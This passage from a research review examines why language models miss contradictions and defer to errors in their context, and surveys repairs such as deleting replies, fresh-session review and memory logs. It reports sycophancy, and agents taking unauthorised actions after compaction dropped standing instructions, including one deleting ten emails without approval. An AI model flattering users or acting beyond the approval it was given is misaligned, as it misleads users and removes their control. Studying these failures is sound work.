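| Quarterly company reports | 63,000 | 73% | 61% |
| Non-fiction books from Project Gutenberg | 109,000 | 52% | 45% |
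| Disclosures for municipal bonds | 123,000 | 43% | 40% |

Recall was lowest in the longest documents, but length wasn't the only influence. GPT-5 did better on company reports than on credit analyses, even though the credit analyses were about a fifth as long. The labour reports were probably easy partly because they had few tables and their analysis was simple.

The models also found errors that the experts hadn't planted. The researchers had people grade GPT-5's reports on a sample of the test documents, and 52.5% were real inconsistencies. On 50 papers about language technology, 136 of 196 new reports (69%) were real. The graders often found it difficult to decide whether a report was real. The financial experts initially agreed on only 58.8% of the reports and settled the rest by discussion.

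Results varied much more on natural errors that people had already found. In 25 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, GPT-5 found that error in 12. Analysts had found mistakes in 45 financial reports, mostly in long tables, and the best models found only 7% to 11% of those mistakes. Yet about half of the errors GPT-5 reported in a sample of these documents were real, so it was often finding errors that the analysts had not. Nobody knows how many errors the documents contain in total, so recall on natural errors measures only the share of human-found errors that a model also finds.

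The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a draft of their own paper, after planting one error in it. Gemini found the planted error and GPT-5 missed it, but together the models found five real mistakes that the team hadn't noticed. For example, the draft said a test set had 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. Gemini also objected to the statement that the best models miss "almost half" of the errors, since a recall of 64% means they miss only 36%. The researchers thought the phrase was fair and kept it.

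Precision can be far lower when a document has many rules and exceptions. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes two tests in which a model had access to a whole specification. The model reported 9 inconsistencies in one test and 16 in the other, and none of them was valid. It often reported a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Giving the model groups of related rules instead of the whole specification produced 221 reports, of which 3 were valid.

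An incomplete list can still be useful when precision is higher, because checking a suspected error is usually quicker than finding one. According to *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with an AI tool that suggested possible ones.

### Where the statements are and how long the text is

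*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models often used a fact better when it was near the beginning or end of a long context than when it was in the middle. This weakness matters more when a model is looking for contradictions, because it has to find every statement involved. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each statement, it will find a single fact 90% of the time, but all three parts of a contradiction like the one about Ms Lee only about 73% of the time.

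By 2025, the effect of position had almost disappeared in some models but not in others. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels and tested four of the smaller or cheaper commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 98% of questions correctly in contexts of up to a million tokens, wherever the facts were. DeepSeek-V3.2 was similarly stable up to its limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini became much less accurate beyond about 100,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 still did worse on facts in the middle of the text, where its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% before recovering towards the end.

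Telling GPT-5 mini to say so if an answer wasn't in the text, an instruction intended to prevent invented answers, made it overlook facts that were there. At its full context length of 272,000 tokens, it repeated stated facts correctly 89% of the time without the instruction and 72% with it.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also argue that scattering facts across a text causes errors that position can't explain. This would matter for finding contradictions, since the conflicting statements may be far apart, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions about stated facts correctly when most of the facts were near the ends of the text, and none when they clustered around the middle. Position alone could explain that result. Claude Haiku 4.5 made poor inferences when the facts were near the ends, which fits their argument better, but each arrangement had only one quiz per prompt.

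The position of a contradicting statement can affect whether a model reports the contradiction, even in a short text. Islam and colleagues placed the statement either before or after the other rules. The order affected the reasoning models' performance, but some did better when the statement came first and others when it came last.

Some models now have little difficulty finding two separate statements in a long text when the question indicates what to look for. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on long texts containing two relevant statements. GPT-5 correctly cited one statement in 95.1% of cases and the other in 98.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash cited each in more than 99%. When the text contained a contradiction, both models still answered accurately but supported their answers with the right evidence less often.

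Length can also lower accuracy when the model has to compare two texts. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models can detect false claims in summaries of novels. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 75.5% with 16,000 tokens of context to 66.5% with 32,000, and was about the same (67.0%) with 100,000.

Controlling for document type and error type, Lovering and colleagues found that the two best models' recall fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens in a document. This is a correlation, and longer documents may be harder in other ways. The experts who planted the errors put most of them in the first half of the documents, so the study doesn't show how an error's position affects recall.

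*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) separated length from difficulty by keeping synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens while making the tasks harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the simplest versions, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became more difficult. The memo packets were about half as long, at 65,000 tokens, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to find the exact set of conflicts in most of them by reading alone. For these models, the difficulty of the task seems to matter at least as much as the length of the text.

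## Why models defer to what is already in the context

GPT-5.6 Sol had not given an earlier wrong answer when it failed to pick out the conflicting memos. In most of the other experiments, the context already contained a wrong statement, and the model followed it. This deference has four main explanations. They could all be true at once, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Premise | Prediction that sets it apart |
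|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A text predictor treats past errors as a sign that more will follow | More errors in the context lead to more new errors, even if the model doesn't endorse the old ones |
| Training examples | The answers that models learned from rarely contain corrections | A model corrects itself more often if it has trained on texts that contain corrections |
| Role | The "assistant" label suppresses correction | Changing how the model represents the label changes how often it corrects an error, even if the text stays the same |
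| Reward for agreement | Training rewarded replies that agreed with the user | A model defers more when the user has taken a side |

### Imitation

Pre-training teaches a model to predict how documents continue, and a document's quality tends to be fairly consistent throughout. A page of sums with one mistake probably comes from a careless writer, so it probably contains others. A good predictor should therefore expect more errors after seeing one.

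Suppose nine in ten writers are careful and get 1% of their sums wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. Before seeing any sums, a predictor should expect this share of errors:

**0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, or 3.9%**

A careless writer is 30 times as likely to get a given sum wrong, so a single error changes the odds that the writer is careful from 9 to 1 to only 0.3 to 1. The probability that the writer is careless rises to 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, and the expected share of errors becomes:

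**0.23 × 0.01 + 0.77 × 0.30 ≈ 0.23, or 23%**

The numbers are invented, but they show how one error can lead to others even if the predictor never treats the first as correct. This would explain why failed drafts misled the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, even when the models were told that the drafts were wrong. It also fits self-conditioning, in which accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose.

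The explanation also holds only if models keep this habit after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that the Assistant is just one of the characters a model learned to simulate. If so, once the Assistant has made mistakes in a conversation, the model may go on simulating it as a character that makes mistakes.

Imitation is a less convincing explanation when a model accepts a user's wrong formula and then applies it perfectly, as in the farmer's conversation. If the model were imitating careless work, it should also get some of the arithmetic wrong.

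### Behaviour that persists from one reply to the next

If models imitate their own earlier replies, both good and bad habits should persist. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated conversations with three open models. They recorded whether each reply contained a hallucination (which here included any wrong answer to a factual question), a refusal, or sycophancy.

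The persistence score is the probability that a behaviour follows a reply that showed it, plus the probability that it is absent after a reply without it. If earlier replies make no difference, the score is 1. The amount above 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a reply that showed it than after one that didn't. With one set of harmful requests, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time otherwise, so the score was 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59.

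The score averaged 1.31 across the six datasets, but this overstates the influence of earlier replies. The researchers had put similar questions next to each other, and a model would refuse two similar harmful requests even without its earlier replies in the context. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared.

A better test used only questions that had followed both a reply with the behaviour and a reply without it. The researchers ran it only on Llama 3.1 8B. Each score in the last column is the sum of the two probabilities they report.

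| Behaviour and dataset | Three models, similar questions in a row | Llama 3.1 8B, same questions after either kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user gives the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user gives a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |

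In this test, the kind of reply that came before changed the probability of a behaviour by between 3 and 20 percentage points. This is much smaller than the 59-point effect for refusals in the main experiment, though the comparison is rough because the main experiment averaged three models.

The sycophancy results support imitation in particular, because a model that has already flattered the user is more likely to do so again. If training had only given the model a fixed tendency to agree, its previous reply shouldn't affect the next one. Reward may still explain how often a model flatters.

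Simhi and colleagues also describe models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. They averaged a model's activations at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was wider for more persistent behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 combinations of model and dataset. But they didn't test whether altering the activations changed the behaviour. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about as wide, so a wide angle alone doesn't make a behaviour persist.

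### Training examples without corrections

A model may also fail to correct itself because its training data contains few examples of an assistant doing so. The sample answers in ordinary instruction data are usually finished and correct. A person who rates replies will probably prefer "The answer is 2" to "The answer is 3. Wait, that's wrong, it's 2." Training on such preferences teaches a model to answer correctly the first time, but not how to correct a mistake.

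Tsui counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight training datasets. In all five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two large sets of reasoning traces.

The contrast is less clear-cut than these medians make it look. A third reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero. The counts don't adjust for length, and a long trace is likely to contain more of any word than a short answer. The list of markers also includes "But" and "No", which often have nothing to do with correcting a mistake.

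The models could write corrections. On school word problems, they used nearly three times as many correction markers in response to errors labelled as the user's as in response to their own. Fine-tuning one model on reasoning traces considerably reduced its blind spot, which is the strongest evidence that the training data matters.

However, training on corrections isn't always enough. The Qwen3 models still had a blind spot with their reasoning mode off, possibly because they had learned to correct themselves only in the format where their training data contained corrections. A lack of sample corrections might also explain why a model never starts to correct an error. Contextual drag is harder to explain this way, because reasoning models with reasoning on made errors similar to those in a draft even after they had checked the draft and rejected it. The lack of samples also doesn't explain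 why models accept users' errors, since the missing examples are of assistants correcting themselves.

### The conversational-role direction

The same error can get a different response under a different label, so the label itself may suppress correction. Tsui tested this inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded each model's activations at the last token of an error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. He then subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over many problems:

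**role direction = average of (activations under the model's label − activations under the user's label)**

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one problem. The directions from different sets of problems were also more similar than expected by chance, so they don't seem to encode particular errors.

Tsui then placed an error in the model's own reply and subtracted a multiple of this direction from one layer's activations at the error's last token. This technique, called steering, moved the model's internal state towards the one it would have if the error were the user's, without changing the text. As a control, he pushed the activations equally far in a random direction. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer when he subtracted three times the role direction, which he had computed from the school word problems alone.

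| Model and questions | Model's label | Model's label, steered | Model's label, random push | User's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, school word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder mathematics | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, school word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
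| Qwen, harder mathematics | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering clearly beat the random push in every row except Qwen's trivial questions, where the blind spot was already small. Stronger steering raised accuracy on the school problems to 31.4% for Llama and 60.8% for Qwen, still well below their accuracy under the user's label. On the trivial questions, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 48.6% to 27.3%. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant message before correcting the error, as if its own text were a user's message that needed a reply.

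Tsui claims an effect of role, not authorship, because the experiment never varied who wrote the error. Changing the label also changed the error's position in the conversation, so the direction may encode either or both. The result shows that a model treats text differently depending on its place in the conversation, but not that it recognises its own work.

The role direction also isn't the only thing that makes models less likely to correct errors. Adding the word "Wait" after an error made both models much more likely to correct it, but barely moved their activations along the role direction. The shift was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 times the direction in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, whereas steering by subtracting less than twice the direction had little effect. Tsui suggests that "Wait" works through an association from pre-training, where such words often come before a second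 look.

The assistant label is probably not the main cause of deference, because models also miss errors in text without that label. They often accept a user's wrong equation, and the drafts that caused contextual drag were in the prompt, not the model's reply.

### Whether a model recognises its own writing

To separate the effects of authorship and role, an experiment has to compare text that a model wrote with text by others under the same label. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) did this in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using replies to the same 20 prompts from Llama 3.1 70B and four other models. They showed Llama each reply under the assistant label, under the user label and without a label, and measured how confidently it predicted each next token.

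Llama was more confident when reading its own text, regardless of how the text was labeled. Labeling text as the assistant's also raised its confidence, even when Llama hadn't written it. Without post-training, Llama was almost equally confident when reading its own text and other models' text, so pre-training alone doesn't produce the first effect.

Another model, OLMo 3 32B, is available at several stages of training, and comparing them shows when the effect appears. After training on sample answers, it was more confident about its own text only under the assistant label. After further training on preferences between answers, it was more confident about its own text under every label. Confidence therefore depends on who wrote the text as well as on the role label, but the researchers didn't test whether models correct fewer errors in text they wrote themselves.

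A model may become more confident in its own answer partly because the answer contains nothing unexpected, so the effect may not require the model to have any concept of itself. A model's own text consists largely of words to which it assigned high probability, and unsurprising words made even the base version of Llama more confident about what came next. When the researchers altered the activations that represent surprise in the post-trained version, its confidence changed accordingly.

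Some models can also judge whether they meant to write something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident. But if the researchers had added the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it.

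The researchers repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern only after the forced reply, while the model read the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The word appeared under the assistant label in every case, so the models must have used something besides the label, apparently their internal state from before the reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

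Models can fail to notice that a reply attributed to them was inserted by someone else. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, flagged only 9% to 35% of inserted replies that opposed its preferences, though it never flagged a reply it had written itself.

Models may not check whether an earlier answer was their own unless someone asks. In one of Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests, the user asked Llama to think of a food, and the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is". When asked, Llama usually reported the insertion. It stopped doing so when the researchers replaced its stored activations for the request with those for a request about haggis, even if they made the swap after Llama had finished describing haggis. Llama evidently compared the answer with those activations only when it had to report whether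 the answer was inserted. A model might therefore report an inserted answer when asked, but build on it in an ordinary conversation.

These results also bear on planted errors, which are likely to surprise the model and don't match what it was about to write. An error the model made itself lacks both warning signs. This may be why models in the study by Khullar and colleagues overrated code most when they had actually written it.

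### Reward for agreement

Training on human ratings may have taught models to agree with users, which could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell much more after the user's errors than after its own.

Reward for agreement is a much weaker explanation of why models defer to their own earlier answers. When the farmer asks "are you sure?", the agreeable response is to doubt the figure of 2.36, not to defend it. Reward for agreement also doesn't explain self-conditioning, because a running total contains no opinion to agree with. A different reward, for polished answers, might discourage a model from correcting itself.

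Kumaran and colleagues doubted that sycophancy fully explained Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice, partly because Gemma barely overreacted to supporting advice. But the experiment is a weak test of that explanation because the adviser was another language model, and training that makes a model agree with users would not necessarily make it agree with a third party.

Li, Chu and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the influence of users and documents. Documents usually had slightly more influence than users, which counts against reward as the main cause, at least when users state their claims calmly.

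### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a single mathematical cause for the self-correction blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, and text generation as a matrix that acts on it repeatedly. The matrix's spectral radius determines whether the disturbance fades or persists. According to their theory, a blind spot occurs exactly when the radius is at least 1.

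Several of the theory's assumptions don't match how models and the benchmark work. It assumes that each token's internal state equals the previous token's state plus an update, but in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, such updates run from layer to layer within a token. It also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as an internal disturbance. Tsui planted both as fixed text, so the theory doesn't describe the experiment it is supposed to explain.

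Petrova and Vejsiu's argument also contradicts itself. To explain why "Wait" works, they derive a threshold that the word's effect has to stay below, then state the theorem with the inequality reversed. They test it at a radius of 0.95, where their theory predicts there is no blind spot to remove. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but the separate figures (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The theory adds no support to any of the four explanations.

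### Conflicts that models never find

None of the four explanations accounts well for missed conflicts in long texts. When a model reads 700 memos, it has given no earlier answer and the user has taken no side. All the memos have the same label, so the role direction can't favour one over another. Imitation might lead a model to write an inconsistent report after reading inconsistent memos, but it doesn't explain why the model overlooks a particular pair of conflicting memos.

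Training examples and reward could help explain why a model that finds a conflict doesn't mention it. If sample answers rarely point out that sources disagree, a model may learn to pick one source and answer from it. Tsui's counts don't cover this, because they measure corrections, not reports of disagreement. Format instructions also play a part, as GPT-5.2's answers about the two singers showed.

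Failing to find a conflict is a different problem from deferring to the context. GPT-5.6 Sol got every packet of memos right once a script combined the facts, even though the script didn't change the model's training or its attitude to the user. Activations also suggest that models fail to detect some conflicts that take several steps to notice. The most likely cause of these failures is the difficulty of comparing many statements, not deference to any of them.

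## Repairs that change what the model reads

A model can't build on an earlier answer that isn't in its context. Several repairs therefore leave the model unchanged and edit the text it receives, for example by deleting its earlier replies, summarising them or starting a new conversation. Deleting the model's replies from the farmer's chat would remove the figure of 2.36 cubic metres, so the model would have to work out the capacity again. But the farmer's message would still contain the wrong formula, so the model might well get 2.36 again. These repairs mostly help with a model's own mistakes, and they can also remove text that the model needs.

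### Shortening real conversations

Huang and colleagues compared the full history of logged conversations with four shorter versions. They used 350 conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges each, and GPT-5 judged the quality of the replies and how well they stayed on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a shorter version as with the full history, or better.

| What the model read besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
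|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The user's messages and a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here, because it includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, if the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most 10 percentage points. Still, summaries and the last exchange each used only about an eighth as much text as the full history.

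Summaries also made the new replies about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less old material. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, and later asked for a different function that works on a single text. The model wrote the second function when given summaries, but only reused its old code when given the full history.

Removing the replies altogether did little harm when a message made a new request, as 36.4% of the later messages did. It made Qwen3-4B's and GPT-5.2's answers worse when the message followed up on something earlier. One user, for example, asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model can't identify that reference without the earlier reply. Keeping only the last exchange would fix this, but in the farmer's chat it would remove the data sheet, which is in the first message.

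The replies in these logs came from other chatbots, so the main results don't show how models handle their own replies. When the researchers filled the history with each model's own replies, two of the four models did at least as well without those replies as with them.

All these results depend on GPT-5's judgement. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 of them on quality, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Removing the replies looked better when GPT-5 was given only the user's messages than when it was given the whole conversation, perhaps because it could no longer detect when a new reply contradicted an old one. No judge can tell whether the person who wrote the message would have been satisfied. Removing the replies also recovered some of the lost accuracy on the maths problems described earlier, which is stronger evidence because those problems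 have known answers.

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide each time whether to keep them. It calculates:

**score = P − λ × (length of the earlier replies ÷ average length)**

*P* is the estimated probability that GPT-5 would prefer the reply written with the full history, and λ sets how heavily length counts against keeping that history. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the earlier replies stay. With GPT-5.2, this filter retained over 99% of the performance of always keeping them while using 87% of the tokens.

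The filter removed only 13% of the tokens, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The classifier also predicted GPT-5's preference poorly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.61.

### Deleting, masking and restating

In the video study by Suresh and colleagues, deleting a model's earlier replies before its final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in six models. Deletion also moves the text after those replies to earlier positions in the context. Because models use the position of each token, some of the gain could come from the new positions rather than from the missing replies.

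Masking makes the model skip its earlier replies while every other token keeps its original position number. It raised accuracy by 2.2 to 12.6 points in five open models, so a change of position can't explain the gains. The control is imperfect because the model still processes a slightly shorter text. But the masked replies made up only about 1% of the prompt, and video frames made up nearly all the rest, so the shorter length is unlikely to explain the gains either.

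Deletion is usually more convenient than masking because it works with any model, while masking requires access to the model's internals. Their scores were within two points of each other. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to ignore its earlier answers didn't help.

The next table compares three repairs: deletion, restating the whole question at the end of the conversation, and starting over with everything in one prompt. The single-prompt figures differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from a different run.

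| Model | Conversation | Replies deleted | Question restated | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6% | 50.8% | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 25.8% | 31.4% |

Starting a new chat worked best for every model, but it isn't essential. In another version, the user sent several messages with no information ("Let me get my thoughts in order first") and then asked the whole question at once. GPT-4.1 scored 56.0%, almost the same as with a single prompt, compared with 50.4% when the user restated the question after a real conversation. Old guesses and scattered clues, rather than the number of messages, seem to lower the score.

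Suresh and colleagues also tried replacing only the replies that contradicted a clue, which they could check automatically on four of the five tasks. This gained 0.8 to 5.0 points. In five of the six models, the gain was smaller than from deleting every reply. Apparently a guess can do harm even if no clue has ruled it out.

A fresh start was easy in this study because a program could join all the clues into one prompt. In a real conversation, someone has to decide what the new prompt should include. Suppose the farmer and the model agree early on to leave the top 10 centimetres of the hopper empty, and the farmer forgets to mention it in the new chat. The model will then correctly calculate the volume of the full hopper, and so order too many sacks.

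### Cleaning up a failed draft

A model can try to clean up a failed solution in its context before using it. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the model revised the solution. In the second, the model wrote a general strategy for the problem without looking at the solution, then used the strategy to keep only the steps that seemed correct and useful.

The table shows average accuracy for six open models. The unchanged-draft column comes from a test that, like the repaired versions, did not ask the model to check the draft before answering.

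| Problems | No draft | Failed draft, unchanged | Revised | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Understanding code (CRUXEval) | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Revising the draft restored the average score in mathematics but left it almost 19 points short in science. The researchers suspect that the draft's errors still influence the model while it revises. Filtering was more consistent, perhaps because it partly amounts to starting over, but it matched or beat the score without a draft in only 5 of the 18 combinations of model and problem set.

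The averages also hide large differences between models. Nemotron-32B scored 80.4% in mathematics without a draft and 92.0% with a filtered one, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 45.8%. Some of Nemotron's gain may come from the extra work of writing a strategy, which it didn't do without a draft.

Both methods at least double the compute needed for an answer. If a draft is known to be wrong, discarding it makes more sense, because starting over takes less compute and the results are on average about as good or better. Cleaning is more useful when nobody knows whether the draft is right, because correct drafts generally help. But then the model has to rely on its own judgement of which steps to keep.

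### A reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation

The self-correction blind spot suggests another repair, which is to have finished work reviewed without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece, either in the original conversation or in a new session that contained only the finished work.

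A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, barely better than the 27.1% for one review in the original conversation, and the difference could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation did clearly worse than the new session, at 21.7%, because it found fewer errors and raised more false alarms. So if a model checks its work twice, the second check should probably be in a new session. Neither kind of review was thorough, since the one in the new session found only 27% of the errors.

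Song excluded one set of reviews done in the original conversation because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Including that set would have given the new session a statistically significant advantage. The remaining reviews also lack raw model output, so nobody can fully verify them. Because the errors were planted, the test may understate how much a new session helps with mistakes the model made itself.

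A different model may notice different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the same planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come more from using a strong reviewer than from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

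A reviewer can also be too critical. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3 and was the only one to raise accuracy significantly. The self-reviewer's rejections of correct answers did little damage only because the revising model usually gave the same answer again, as it did in 15 of 18 cases.

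The benefit also depends on how carefully the first model has already checked its work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 did better when it reviewed its own draft, but Claude Opus 4.7, which had already spent more than twice as long on each task, did not.

### What summaries lose

Agents that work for hours eventually fill their context window. Many then use compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the summary replaces it. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) condensed ten-turn conversations by up to 72% with no loss of accuracy across 13 models. Longer histories are harder to summarise. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model compressing 96,000 tokens tends to write short and inconsistent summaries.

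Standing instructions are especially easy to lose during compaction. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. After compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in tests of this kind, summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's instructions. Extracting the instructions and storing them alongside the summary preserved most of them.

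The same paper suggests that rewriting a history loses more information than shortening it. Its evidence is that agents solved as many software problems when placeholders replaced old tool results as when a model summarised them. But an agent can often rerun a tool to get a removed result, while it can't recover a removed instruction the user gave only once.

A summary can also turn a mistake into an apparent fact. If the farmer's chat were summarised as "The hopper holds 2.36 cubic metres", the formula would be lost and nobody could spot the error. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone, and that prose summaries tend to drop where a claim came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed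 on its use. This led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when each memory was stored with a label showing how much authority its source had.

Outdated memories cause similar problems. When facts changed back and forth, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Deleting entries that newer facts contradicted kept the agents accurate.

These losses don't always show up in benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no method consistently beat an agent's default summary on long tasks, even when the agent could consult a file containing the full history. But according to the paper, much of the context in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

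### Searching the full record

A system can store everything outside the context and let the model search it when a question comes up, instead of deciding in advance what to keep. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Scroll. It saves every message and tool result in a permanent, numbered log. The model writes short programs to search the log and reads only what those programs print.

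One test question, about a history of roughly ten million tokens, shows how this can uncover a conflict. The user asks whether someone called Pamela has ever helped coordinate with vendors or saved setup time at events. The model, Qwen3.8-Max, proceeded as follows:

1. **Search for one side.** A search for "Pamela vendor" found passages in which Pamela supervised vendors and saved the user time.
2. **Search for the other side.** A search for Pamela's name with words such as "didn't" and "never" found a message from 15 July 2023. In it, the user said that Pamela hadn't briefed any entertainers or saved any coordination time, and called the idea a misunderstanding.
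3. **Check who made each statement.** A passage from 22 August credited Pamela with saving 15 minutes, but the assistant had written it. The model read the surrounding messages and found that the user had confirmed the claim. Pamela had called three vendors for ratings, which saved time on follow-up.
4. **Look for later reversals.** A search of the remaining history for further corrections about Pamela found none.

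The model replied that the record was contradictory. The user's correction made clear that Pamela had not saved setup time, but her later calls had saved some follow-up work. The answer received full marks, though it took ten steps and about 104,000 input tokens.

The third step matters because an assistant's suggestion that Pamela supervise the vendors isn't evidence that she did. The model had been instructed to treat only the user's own messages as evidence about the user, so it didn't come up with this rule unaided. The last step doesn't prove that no reversal followed, though the researchers say it does, because a search for words like "correction" and "didn't" could have missed a later message such as "Pamela ran the whole setup after all".

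On questions about contradictions, Scroll scored 88.1 out of 100, compared with 32.5 to 58.8 for three other memory systems. Those systems used different models, so the gap isn't entirely due to the method. A fairer comparison kept the same model, Qwen3.8-Max, but replaced the original messages with summaries, which cut the overall score on the benchmark from 73.1 to 19.9. On another benchmark, made up of long agent tasks, Scroll scored 86.7% and an agent that summarised its history scored 65.3%. An agent that handled its data with programs but lacked Scroll's log scored 85.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from the programs.

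A complete record doesn't help if the model searches for the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues describe a user who asks how to map out a route for a trip and has often said they want to avoid tolls. The model interpreted the question as being about which mapping app the user preferred. None of its 14 searches mentioned tolls or costs, and its answer scored zero. One of its first search results mentioned avoiding tolls, but the model didn't follow up on it.

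## Repairs that change how the model responds

A model can overlook a relevant message that is already in its context, as Scroll's model did with the tolls, and editing the text can't repair that. Other methods leave the text as it is and try to change how the model responds to it. Adding an instruction to the prompt takes the least work, and adding a word to the model's reply takes about as little. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the model itself, so they need training data and computing time. Most of these repairs make a model more likely to question statements, and it may then question correct ones too.

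### Instructions to doubt

Telling a model to correct errors helps most when the model could already avoid them, as DeepSeek-R1-0528 could in the maths test by Feng and colleagues. The same instruction hurt some weak models, including Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy fell from 40.7% to 26.8%.

Instructions are much less effective against the influence of text already in the context. Suresh and colleagues found this with a model's earlier answers, and Cheng and colleagues found it with failed drafts. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring in people, who can still be influenced by a number after someone has discredited it. A model told to ignore a passage still has to process it.

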